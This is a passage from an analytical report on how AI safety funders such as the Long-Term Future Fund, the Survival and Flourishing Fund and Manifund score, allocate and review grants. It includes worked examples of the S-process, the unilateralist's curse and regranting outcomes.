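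Zhang described the typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted 6 to 12 months' pay for a project that excited a mentor but not the fund. The applicant had shown some interest in catastrophic risks and was above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this sort fell a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0. When the proposal was only moderately interesting, the decision depended on the applicant. A stronger record or signs of unusual talent would improve the application's chances, while evidence of deceit or of a tendency to take risky action without consulting others would hurt them.

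Scores further from the threshold meant less, because the managers were trying to work out whether a grant would pass and stopped scoring carefully once the answer was clear. If projects scoring 4.5 did no better than projects scoring 3.5, an outsider would learn little about the managers' judgement, because the managers had hardly tried to tell the two apart.

In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised cases that had narrowly passed or failed. The smallest request was $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The largest was $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. Others included $65,000 for three people to build a test of whether language models pursue goals, and $25,000 for a lawyer to finish a book on governing catastrophic AI risk.

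A reader liked the list but wanted to know which projects had met the fund's standard. Without that information, donors can see roughly what an extra dollar would buy, but they can't judge whether the standard is right. The descriptions also don't mention what might go wrong. One project would study how terrorists could exploit new biotechnology, which is obviously dangerous, but its description covers only the plan and the student's achievements. The managers may well have discussed the danger, but the list was written for donors and doesn't record their reasoning.

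### Scoring possible harm

The fund had a firm rule against funding projects it expected to do more harm than good, however much money it had. In principle, a score of zero meant the grant would do as much good as burning the money, and a negative score meant the project would be harmful even if it were free.

Not all managers used the scale that way. When one manager thought a grant was slightly harmful but wasn't confident, they would usually give it a low positive score so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such a grant a negative score and offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly. Suppose two managers score an application 4, a third mildly suspects that it does harm, and the threshold for funding is 2.9. The application passes with an average of 3.0 if the third manager gives it 1, but fails with an average of 2.3 if the same opinion is scored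 as −1. The fund had briefly tried weighted voting, which might have helped, but dropped it, and the manager who mentioned this had forgotten why.

In 2023, someone in an online discussion said they would have given the fund $300,000 to $400,000 but feared that AI safety work was really advancing AI capabilities. One of the fund's managers replied that nobody could honestly promise that a donation would do good. The manager doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future had much more than a 60–70% chance of turning out positive, and said the most obvious way for the fund's grants to go wrong was by advancing AI capabilities as a side effect.

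The manager also admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well. It could not have listed the ten worst with an estimate of the damage, though it was working on this. The manager guessed that the fund was more careful about capabilities externalities than most or all other big funders with similar aims. Without a list of harmful grants, even the managers could not check whether this was true.

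The reply also described the fund's managers as more optimistic, on average, than most people on LessWrong about making systems like current models safe. This was true whether or not managers were weighted by how much they voted on such grants. On most views of the problem, the manager expected this kind of work to do more than other research to advance AI capabilities as a side effect. A critic of RLHF would therefore see the fund as favouring the research most likely to backfire. The manager thought the fund's views were in line with those of working safety researchers.

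A grantmaker might hope that the good and bad luck would even out over many grants. The manager pictured grants as tosses of a coin slightly biased towards good outcomes. Suppose each of 100 grants has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the outcomes are independent, the total has about a 97% chance of being positive. But grants that rest on the same assumptions tend to succeed or fail together. If $s$ is the standard deviation of one grant's outcome, $n$ the number of grants and $\rho$ the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

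$$s\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

The chance of a positive total is only about 73% with a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, and falls to 60% with $\rho = 1$, the same as for a single grant. The manager thought the real correlation was high, though below 1, and added that one unexpectedly terrible grant could cancel all the good ones.

A second manager, who had recently handled more of the AI safety applications than anyone else, was less worried about side effects. This manager argued that when people from the safety community had advanced capabilities, they had nearly always done so on purpose, with applied RLHF as perhaps the only exception. The manager also thought research aimed at a goal was probably about ten times as effective as research that helped by accident, so safety grants should mostly help safety. Refusing a grant could also do harm. The manager knew people who were interviewing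 for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted a secure job close to safety work, and thought many applicants would be less likely to join such a company if the fund paid them. This claim deserves some weight because it draws on particular people the manager had met, but a fund manager is also more likely to meet people who would prefer a grant.

### What became of 23 grants

Two years earlier, Sempere had tried to find out how some of the fund's grants had turned out. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. By those rounds, the fund had moved from mostly supporting established organisations, under Nick Beckstead, to making smaller and more speculative grants under Habryka and others. Sempere left out five grants, totalling $195,000, because of possible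 conflicts of interest. He did a quick search of Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for the remaining 23, totalling $803,650.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

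Sempere called this a "30 to 40% success rate" and found it intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might be about right for hits-based giving. His table suggests a higher rate. Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 65% of the 17 he could judge. Across all 23, the rate would be 48% if the six unknown grants all failed and 74% if they all succeeded. The eleven grants received about 40% of the money, so he may have been thinking of the share of money, or he may have used a stricter definition of success.

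The unknown grants received 36% of the money. Sempere first took a lack of visible results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder who relied only on a search would have misjudged these grants.

A grant can also meet expectations without doing good. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere calculated a cost of roughly seven cents per view and rated the grant more successful than expected. He noted that the videos' value depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure. A $50,000 grant kept a community centre in Moscow open until it could support itself. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected, based mostly on the organiser's own account.

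One commenter had the opposite reaction to his and thought so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk. The table can't settle this because, as another commenter pointed out, a single grant could have produced 99% of the benefit and still be only one of the 23, perhaps one that had done less well than hoped. Sempere also had no category for grants that did harm, so a project that achieved everything it promised and sped up dangerous AI would count as a success.

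He did find that applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to perform significantly better. Funders could select for such experience, but that would favour people who can afford to work for free until they have something to show.

### Why the individual verdicts stayed private

Sempere wrote an assessment of every grant he judged but published only the ones on Miles and the Moscow centre. Miles was a public figure whose numbers anyone could look up, and Sempere asked the Moscow organiser's permission. He showed the full document to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful.

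He expected many recipients to find a public assessment unfair or stressful. Researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and a published verdict could lead others to treat them poorly, although most had probably taken a reasonable risk that failed. His judgements were also speculative. An organisation with a staff and a reputation could respond to a mistaken assessment, but a mistake about a 23-year-old with one grant might count against that person in every later application.

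Keeping the verdicts private has drawbacks too. Readers can't check how he sorted the grants, so they can't tell whether his idea of failure matches theirs. Other funders can't learn from the failures and may pay for the same unsuccessful plan again. Recipients can't correct errors in assessments they have never seen. Publishing only when the recipient is well known or agrees also makes the results look better than they are, and both of the assessments he published were favourable. Someone who had read the full document said that it contained few big surprises and that a regular reader of the forums could guess most of the verdicts. If so, the secrecy hurt outside donors more than insiders, who lost little.

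The fund's managers had the same difficulty. When a member of the public asked Zhang and the other managers which past grants they disagreed with, one answered in general terms that the fund had supported too much biology. Another said that naming applicants might look like "punching down" and would make applying riskier. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 recipients, who had received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Some were at the start of their careers and did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism.

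Fictional examples protect applicants, but outsiders can't check them. Publishing results by type of grant might be a better compromise. For example, the fund could report how many people who received money to learn new skills were doing useful research three years later. In 2023 the managers said they were working on such reviews with outside groups. With a few dozen grants of each type, the fund could publish results without identifying anyone, though the reviewers would still have to decide what counts as useful research.

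### Ten days to judge the judges

Most donors to the fund could not assess its grants, so they needed someone to assess the fund. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, tried to do this in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). It recommended the Long-Term Future Fund and allotted it half the budget of a new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. The other half went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

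Giving What We Can thought the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. It also thought the fund could use much more money, and knew of no clearly better option for donors. Its two main criticisms were that the managers' written reasons for grants needed to be fuller, more varied and better, and that the managers took too long to answer applicants. In 2023 the managers put the typical wait at about a month and the average at about two months, while the fund was promising on its website to answer within eight weeks. Giving What We Can blamed both problems mainly on the fund's trouble keeping up with a surge in applications.

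Giving What We Can spent only about 10 researcher-days on each organisation it reviewed that year, much of it on planning and correspondence. The poor records must have made the evaluation harder, because evaluators can hardly judge reasons that nobody wrote down.

*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) is more explicit about the limits of such evaluations. The evaluators had little expertise in catastrophic risks, and experts in the field "often disagree on whether a grant is positive or negative". Projects were often too new to have a track record, and there was no accepted measure of success. Townsend thought Longview's process had less room for improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but would not conclude that its grants did more good. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to fund projects that nobody else would. Townsend disclosed that Giving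 What We Can had started the Longview fund. Giving What We Can also shared a parent organisation, Effective Ventures, with the Long-Term Future Fund.

Giving What We Can's recommendation is decent evidence that the fund's managers were making a serious effort and that donors had no obviously better place to give. But it is poor evidence that the grants made AI safer, because Giving What We Can had no way to settle the disagreements about harm that the managers could not settle. Its even split between the two funds was reasonable, given that it didn't know which was better.

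Giving What We Can did not repeat its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund before the fund closed. Giving What We Can (2025) reviewed only two evaluators that year, GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which both work on global health and wellbeing, and listed the fund among its next priorities.

### The end of the fund

According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the fund no longer takes applications or donations. The fund's lead explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders now make many small AI safety grants and that the managers have other work they find more valuable. Some of the most exciting grants had also been legally awkward or risky for the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. The lead had begun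 to avoid considering some of them because of the trouble they would cause.

The managers chose not to hand the name to a new team, because the lead thought the fund's record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement" and that new managers should earn their own reputation. This matters to donors who read Sempere's table or the 2023 evaluation as a verdict on a method of grantmaking, because the scale from −5 to +5 is easy to copy but the people who chose the scores have left.

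EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin. The Long-Term Future Fund had relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations, because its lead thought full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of any area. The new fund will have full-time staff, who should at least answer applicants faster. EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000 and promises quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026. Its launch announcement gives no scoring scale or threshold.

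The old fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers gave a quarter of it to the new fund and kept control of the rest. They planned to distribute much of the remainder through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just launched. Because Habryka was also one of the fund's managers, the platform waived its fees on the money. A commenter pointed out that the fees were a smaller problem than the managers judging friends and former colleagues, which was inevitable in such a small field.

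In *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can warns donors that its 2023 conclusion does not apply to the new fund. It is somewhat encouraged that the old managers chose to hand over money they could have distributed themselves. It plans to evaluate the new fund once there are enough grants to examine, most likely in early 2027.

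## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: money follows the most enthusiastic judge

Each judge at the Survival and Flourishing Fund directs a share of the money, so an applicant needs only one judge who sees no better use for that money. A project that one judge loved and two found dull would have a good chance there. The same project could easily fail at the Long-Term Future Fund, which averaged its managers' scores.

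Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The fund distributed about $2 million in its late 2019 round, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2025 its judges recommended $34.33 million in grants. About $29 million of that was for AI work and $2.5 million for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

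### How a round works

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Its judges, known as recommenders, enter their opinions in an app that keeps recalculating how much each applicant would get. A round has four to twelve recommenders, and the funders always make the final decision, according to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has been a recommender four times and described the steps in detail after his first round, in 2021. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he reports that the core process has stayed the same since, apart from a new preliminary round of evaluation.

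Tallinn first lists candidate recommenders, looking for a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people, and leaves part of the final choice to chance. The recommenders then look through the applications, declare any conflicts of interest and vote on how to handle them. A recommender with a conflict may answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion and can't fund that applicant.

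For each applicant, every recommender draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. In 2021, recommenders defined each curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the curve bends in between. They also rated an imaginary applicant called "hold", which represented keeping the money for a later round.

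The app shows where recommenders disagree, and they vote on which disagreements to discuss. They can change their curves until the end of the last meeting. Tallinn uses similar curves to set how far he defers to each recommender. In 2021 the largest amount directed by any recommender was about twice the smallest.

Finally, the app divides the money by having the recommenders take turns and using each one's curves to decide where that person's next dollars should go (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In 2021, each turn was worth $1,000.

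### Two recommenders and $60,000

Suppose recommenders A and B each have $30,000 to give to three applicants, X, Y and Z, and they take turns giving $10,000 at a time. A values the first dollar to X at 10, and this falls by 2 with every $10,000 X receives. A values a dollar to Y at 4 and a dollar to Z at −5, because A thinks Z does harm. B values the first dollar to Z at 9, and this falls by 3 with every $10,000 Z receives. B values a dollar to either X or Y at 2.

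| Turn | A's best remaining use | B's best remaining use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, at 10 | Z, at 9 |
| 2 | X, at 8 | Z, at 6 |
| 3 | X, at 6 | Z, at 3 |

X and Z get $30,000 each and Y gets nothing, even though the average rating for Y's first dollar is 3 and for Z's is 2. If the two recommenders had averaged their curves and used the result to allocate the whole $60,000, X would have received $30,000 or $40,000, Y the rest, and Z nothing.

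A's belief that Z does harm made no difference. Z would have received the same $30,000 if A had rated it +5, because A would still have spent every turn on X. Mowshowitz noticed in 2021 that it hardly mattered to the result whether a recommender thought a project was unimpressive or terrible.

One advantage of taking turns over averaging is that a judge can't gain influence by inflating every rating. If A multiplied every rating by ten, A's money would go to the same places as before, whereas in a simple average A would outweigh B. Open Philanthropy's committee averaged dollar amounts, which gave its members a reason to exaggerate.

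Recommenders can still gain by hiding their real opinions. If recommenders A and B both love project X, A could pretend to be lukewarm, let B pay for X, and spend the money on project Y. Mowshowitz thought there were many such opportunities in 2021 but that everyone had tried to cooperate and be honest. Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka built around the same process, reduces the temptation by splitting a project's cost among the people who back it, with those who have more money to give paying a larger share.

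### Why follow the enthusiast?

A funder who trusted A and B equally could reasonably object to this result. Z's $30,000 does 15 units of harm by A's figures and 9 + 6 + 3 = 18 units of good by B's, for an average of +1.5. The same money would have done 12 units of good at Y by A's figures and 6 by B's, for an average of +9. So Y was the better grant, if the figures can be taken at face value.

But the ratings may understate how much the recommenders think the applicants differ. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of how much good different organisations do should vary by factors of ten or a hundred, and that nobody in the 2021 round had entered numbers so far apart. The recommenders had mostly put the applicants in order. B may therefore believe that Z is worth ten times what a 9 implies, which would make Z's average (180 − 15) ÷ 2 = +82.5, though A may also have understated the harm.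 Since nobody can tell how one recommender's 9 compares with another's, there is some case for a method that uses each person's ratings only to compare that person's own options.

In a field without shared standards, averaging ratings also tends to favour projects that nobody objects to. A recommender who thinks advanced AI will need a new mathematical theory and one who thinks only regulation can help might both give a training course a middling rating, though neither thinks it is the best use of the money. If each can back their own first choice, the fund supports one project that should do a lot of good if the first recommender is right and another that should do a lot if the second is. This suits a funder who believes in hits-based giving.

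The argument is strongest when a failed project only wastes money. If the regulation campaign turns officials against AI safety, it may undo some of what the mathematicians achieve.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any member of a group can act alone, the group tends to do too many harmful things, because the most optimistic member decides. This is called the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if everyone is careful and well-meaning, since one member will usually overestimate the benefits of acting more than the others do.

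Suppose a project would do one unit of harm, so its true value is −1. Each recommender's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, so each has about a 16% chance of thinking the project does good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one recommender thinks so is about 65% with six recommenders and 87% with twelve. Adding recommenders brings in more points of view, but also makes it more likely that at least one of them makes a large mistake in the project's favour.

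The danger is greater when there is more money, because a recommender may then fund anything that looks better than nothing. With less money, a project has to beat the recommender's other options. If only projects that look worth at least +1 get funded, the chance that at least one of six recommenders funds this one falls from 65% to about 13%.

The 2021 round was closer to the first case. Any recommender given all the money would have returned a substantial part of it, because they could not find enough worthwhile applicants. By combining their choices, the recommenders spent almost all of it. An applicant mostly had to convince one of them that a grant was better than doing nothing.

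Mowshowitz generally thinks people are too quick to stop each other from doing things, but he thought the S-process went to the opposite extreme. He suggested that recommenders enter negative numbers, visible to everyone, for projects they considered harmful. Each recommender could then decide how much weight to give a colleague's warning. He admitted he had no formula for combining the numbers that wouldn't reward exaggeration.

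### Whether a recommender can stop a grant

Recommenders had a weak veto at the start of the 2021 round. If one of them objected to a grant, the applicant would still get the money, but the grant would not appear on the fund's public list. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to use this against one organisation, and against two others if they had come any closer to being funded. But he worried that if he could veto a grant and didn't, people would think he approved of it. Others had the same worry, and the group unanimously gave up the veto.

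The fund now publishes recommenders' objections, marking a grant with one asterisk if one recommender wanted to disown it publicly and two if two or more did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) marks two grants this way. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, has two asterisks and a recommended grant of $667,000, and Zig Zag Technology has one asterisk and a recommended $30,000. In 2024 the fund recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute despite at least two objections.

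Under the published rules for 2025 and 2026, recommenders cannot block a grant, but they can reduce one indirectly. Since 2024 the fund has allocated some of the money through a "synthetic mean recommender" whose curves are the average of everyone's, so a low rating reduces the amount a project gets this way. Only about 10% of the money was allocated this way in 2025, and Ovelle Bio still received $108,000 of it.

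The other way is to persuade colleagues or the funder. In 2021 some recommenders at first wanted to fund several organisations that others thought harmful, and many of these ended up with nothing. Mowshowitz believed someone would have issued an ultimatum if one organisation had been about to get money, though he wasn't sure it would have worked. Tallinn can also change the final amounts and make grants outside the process. In 2023 he gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the recommenders had finished, and they then recommended $223,000 for it.

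Persuasion probably works best against harms that are easy to explain. Mowshowitz said one of his greatest frustrations was failing to convey some of the harms he saw. He worried, for example, that paying people for worthless work that looks right encourages more of it. The group did agree that speeding up the development of human-level general AI was quite bad, so an applicant who seemed likely to do that would presumably have met resistance.

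### What the 2021 round rewarded

In its second round of 2021, the fund distributed $9.6 million. Six recommenders, including Mowshowitz, Habryka and Beth Barnes, held four long meetings and did most of the reading and investigating on their own. Afterwards Mowshowitz listed what an applicant should do to get more money, and made clear that he did not want applicants to do these things.

One was to ask for a lot. The app assumed by default that the value of money falls in a straight line from the first useful dollar to the last. Let $v$ be the value of the first dollar to an applicant, $M$ the most money the applicant could use, and $t$ the value of the recommender's next-best option. The recommender keeps giving until the applicant's curve has fallen to $t$, so the grant is

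$$M\left(1-\frac{t}{v}\right)$$

If $v = 10$ and $t = 5$, an applicant who could use $1 million gets $500,000, while an equally good one who could use only $100,000 gets $50,000. An applicant who doubles a plausible budget doubles the grant. A recommender who thought a small organisation should get the full $200,000 it needed could adjust the curve to give it that much, or pretend that it could use $400,000. Mowshowitz considered adjusting the curve a hack, and the recommenders' adjustments did not come close to removing the bias towards large requests. The fund was planning to let recommenders draw any falling curve, which would help, though people would still tend to start from the figure an applicant asked for.

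Organisations that get more than they need may feel pressure to spend it, because a large balance makes it harder to raise money the next year. The recommenders told a few of them not to rush their spending.

Applicants also did better if their work was easy to understand. Recommenders would accept that a proposal to write AI policy papers probably did some good, because it fitted a familiar story about how policy work helps. General promises to gain influence had a similar effect, though Mowshowitz thought it far from clear that such influence led to anything. Applicants with unusual projects had to explain them to people with little time, and a record of small, definite successes looked better than a record of ambitious failures. A single enthusiastic recommender can get a strange project funded, which should make the process good at backing long shots, but that recommender has to understand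 the project first.

Knowing insiders helped applicants, because insiders knew that the fund existed and what it tended to support. Recommenders had no time to find out more about people, so they relied on what they or their friends already thought of them. They also gave organisations connected with effective altruism the benefit of the doubt. Most of the money went to organisations with effective altruism in their branding, although the fund is not formally part of the movement. But close ties to a recommender could also hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to withdraw from the decision on Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, and thought it lost a decent amount of money as a result.

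Obvious risks counted against an applicant, especially if the benefits also looked modest. A cheap project that would probably achieve little but seemed harmless could get funded because there seemed to be no reason to refuse it. The recommenders also punished dishonesty to some degree. One organisation had claimed an impact based on a faulty calculation and did not correct it when told. Mowshowitz and others did their own calculations and found plenty of impact, so the organisation still received a lot of money, but substantially less than it otherwise would have.

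This is one person's account, and Mowshowitz has deep disagreements with effective altruism, so he was perhaps more likely than the other recommenders to notice favours to its members. He praised the others for their effort and honesty. Some of his complaints don't depend on his opinion of the movement, since anyone can check the arithmetic of the curves. He also said that several grants of six or seven figures were made after remarkably little investigation, usually by one person who had spent not very many hours on the applicant.

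### More applicants, more tracks

The shortage of good applicants did not last. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reported more than twice as many applications as in 2021, and consistently better ones. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reported even more good applications, and said many of the organisations were growing beyond what the fund could support. Applicants now had to compete for a recommender's money, which should have weakened the unilateralist's curse.

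The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes how the fund also divided its recommenders into three groups that year. Six served on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track focused on AI concentrating power in governments or companies, and three on a Fairness Track focused on using AI to help people who have little power. All twelve could fund any eligible applicant. The tracks guaranteed some money to views that the main group might have neglected. The fund recommended $19 million in grants that round.

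The fund kept the tracks in 2025, but the money did not go where it had planned:

| Who directed the money in 2025 | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Synthetic mean recommender | No separate estimate | $3.58 million |

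That is about $4.7 million per person on the Freedom Track, $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. The fund did not explain the difference. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, so much of the difference presumably reflects his preferences.

MIRI's funding shows how much can depend on a few people. It got $54,000 in 2024, all from the Freedom Track. In 2025 it got $1,607,000, and all but $46,000 came from the Freedom Track. Two of the six Main Track recommenders that year were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI, and the conflict-of-interest rules barred them from funding it. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, got $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the synthetic mean recommender. Evidently, some organisations that are no recommender's favourite still do well when a share of the money is allocated by the recommenders' average.

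These figures don't show what each track thought of the applicants. A recommender who admired MIRI might still have given it nothing, because once one recommender has given MIRI $1.5 million, the next dollar to MIRI is worth less to the others.

Most of MIRI's money was also conditional. In 2025 the fund began offering matching pledges, which it pays only if an organisation raises money from other donors. MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 elsewhere to collect the same amount from Tallinn. Applicants who chose this option got a boost in the algorithm, and about $9.7 million of the round's total was pledged this way. The fund also publishes suggestions for other donors beyond what Tallinn is funding, such as *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

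For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own specialist recommenders. It expected to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November.

Mowshowitz reports that the main round had better software, including AI tools, and that he could happily have directed far more money than it had. But even after a first filter, the recommenders faced more than 200 applications. The fund expects each recommender to spend about 30 hours on a round, which averages at most nine minutes per application, even with no meetings. Recommenders only have to skim each eligible application, and Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the expected hours. He still thought the process was "clearly breaking down" because there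 were so many applications.

Another 2026 recommender was harsher. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes the process as slow and unpleasant for both applicants and recommenders. The recommender still called the funding decisions moderately good, and guessed that the grants would probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

A recommender with nine minutes per application can hardly become enthusiastic about an applicant they have never heard of. The growth in applications probably makes being known to a recommender more valuable than it was in 2021, though money is scarcer and the average applicant is better. Lightcone Commons tries to deal with this by letting evaluators ignore applications outside the areas they know.

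### Speculation Grants

A round takes six to eight months, and some applicants can't wait that long. For them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has about 40 "speculators", who can each approve grants from their own budget without a committee's agreement, in some cases within a week. The speculators include Yudkowsky, Soares, Habryka and Mowshowitz. Their combined budget was about $20 million in February 2025, up from an initial $4 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*.

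Only applicants with one of these grants can be sure that the recommenders will consider their application, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Many of the grants were for only $10,000 or $20,000. Recommenders can add an applicant without one, but rarely do.

Speculators' budgets grow or shrink depending on what the next round's recommenders think of their choices. The fund tracks this with "impact futures", which are entries in its records that it later converts into additions to speculators' budgets. Speculators don't receive any of this money personally.

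In the fund's own example, a speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the Beta Institute, leaving $150,000. In the next round, the recommenders' curves imply that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent at the value of the round's very best dollar. Tallinn then chooses a total sum $S$ for topping up the speculators' budgets. If $v_i$ is the value of one grant, measured in this way, its maker gets back

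$$S\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

where the sum covers all the Speculation Grants under review. In the example, Tallinn makes $S$ three times the total value of the grants. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget rises to $249,000. If the recommenders had valued her grant at $10,000, she would have got back $30,000 and ended with $180,000.

The multiplier strongly affects whether Alice gains. At three to one, she breaks even if her grant did a third as much good per dollar as the best one. If Tallinn instead sets $S$ to the amount the speculators spent, she gains only if her grant did more good per dollar than their average. The programme then stays the same size, and money shifts to the speculators whose choices the recommenders like best. The fund's formula has no extra penalty for harm, so a grant that the recommenders consider disastrous apparently costs Alice no more than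 one they consider worthless.

This gives the fund a regular score for each person's judgement, which most grantmakers lack. But the score comes a few months after the grant, when the Beta Institute may have produced very little. Alice can best increase her budget by predicting what the recommenders will think, and they can't yet tell whether the grant made AI safer either. Retroactive funding, in which someone pays for work after seeing its results, would give her a reason to look further ahead.

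Speculators and recommenders are also often the same people. Of the nine recommenders who made their names public in 2025, five were on the fund's list of speculators. The fund excludes a recommender's own ratings when it scores that person's grants, which stops them from rewarding themselves, but this doesn't make the other judges independent, since they may share that person's friends and assumptions.

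Speculators can ignore the score if they are willing to risk a smaller budget. In 2024 they gave the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $260,000, and the recommenders later recommended $53,000. The next year speculators gave it $235,000, and the recommenders recommended $85,000. The fund lets an applicant keep whichever sum is larger, so the institute kept the speculators' money both times.

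## Manifund: individual budgets and payment after results

Manifund, a non-profit with a website for funding charitable projects, gives individuals budgets much like those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators. These budgets have lasted, and anyone can read who made each grant, how large it was and why they made it. Manifund also tried to build a market in which investors would back projects and donors would pay for the successes afterwards, but it never got past small trials.

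### One person, one budget

In regranting, a donor gives grantmaking budgets to chosen people, called regrantors, who each decide alone what to fund. A donor may know that someone is a good judge of safety research without knowing which unknown researchers that person would back. Regranting lets the donor use that person's knowledge. It is also fast, because nobody has to convince a committee.

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried regranting on a large scale in 2022, before FTX collapsed later that year. It offered budgets that would expire after six months, and promised to screen grants mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and legal problems (*The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, 2022). The fund recruited more than 100 regrantors and set aside over $100 million. By mid-June they had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, according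 to the Future Fund, although more than half of the regrantors had made none. The fund thought it would not have heard of most of these projects otherwise, but that it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, on its own judgement. So the regrantors seem to have helped more by finding projects than by seeing merit that the staff would have missed.

Manifund began its own programme in 2023, with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. A regrantor recommends a grant and posts the reasons. Manifund then checks that the grant is legal, legitimate and in line with its mission. Its launch rules did not list a separate check for possible harm, which was the Future Fund's first check. This makes the programme more exposed to the unilateralist's curse than the Future Fund's was.

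That year, five well-known people had budgets of up to about $400,000 each, and eleven others had about $50,000 each. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made nine grants, but the five were busy, and until the last weeks of the year much of their money looked likely to go unspent. Several of them then recommended so much funding at once that Manifund had to turn down two grants it would normally have approved. It doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in December.

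In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* puts the total since 2023 at $5.1 million, in 331 grants by 22 regrantors. It lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, about three-quarters of them for roughly $10,000 or less. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up over 40% of the money. The largest recipient was Forethought, which studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI. It got $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from Neel Nanda, who had asked it to apply.

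Manifund's most important choice is who gets a budget as a regrantor. It looks for people who have good taste in projects, at least five hours a month to spare, and contacts that the big funders lack. Disagreement about which work does harm can then become disagreement about the regrantors. The first ten people announced for 2025 included Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize, the company whose launch had angered many people in AI safety. None of the 146 grants came from Besiroglu. A donor who objects to one regrantor can at least give money to another.

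Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) asks donors for $2 million to $5 million, plus 5% for running costs. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), a wish list that includes people who have not yet agreed, argues that being controversial should not disqualify anyone. Manifund also wants to give larger budgets to people whose earlier grants turned out well, which requires a way to judge grant results.

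Posting reasons in public affects the regrantors too. Joel Becker, one of the most active, wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he had treated decisions about his own donations as something of a hobby. As a regrantor, he felt responsible for whether projects happened and did not want to look foolish in front of his professional peers. These pressures probably make regrantors more careful, but the fear of looking foolish could also put them off a strange project that might be worth backing.

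### Manifund's review of its own grants

In 2025, Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, reviewed six of its AI safety regrants in *What makes a good "regrant"?* and called the result low-confidence "hot takes". Richardson picked three favourites and three that fitted the programme less well.

| Project | Regrant | Richardson's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, a new research group | $143,200 from four people | Favourite: the group's first money |
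| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 from two people | Favourite: it had been running on $35,000 a year |
| A survey of AI safety research in 2024 | $9,000 from two people | Favourite: quick, and other donors followed |
| Epoch AI, a new test for AI models | $200,000 from one person | Poorer fit: confidential, and might speed up AI |
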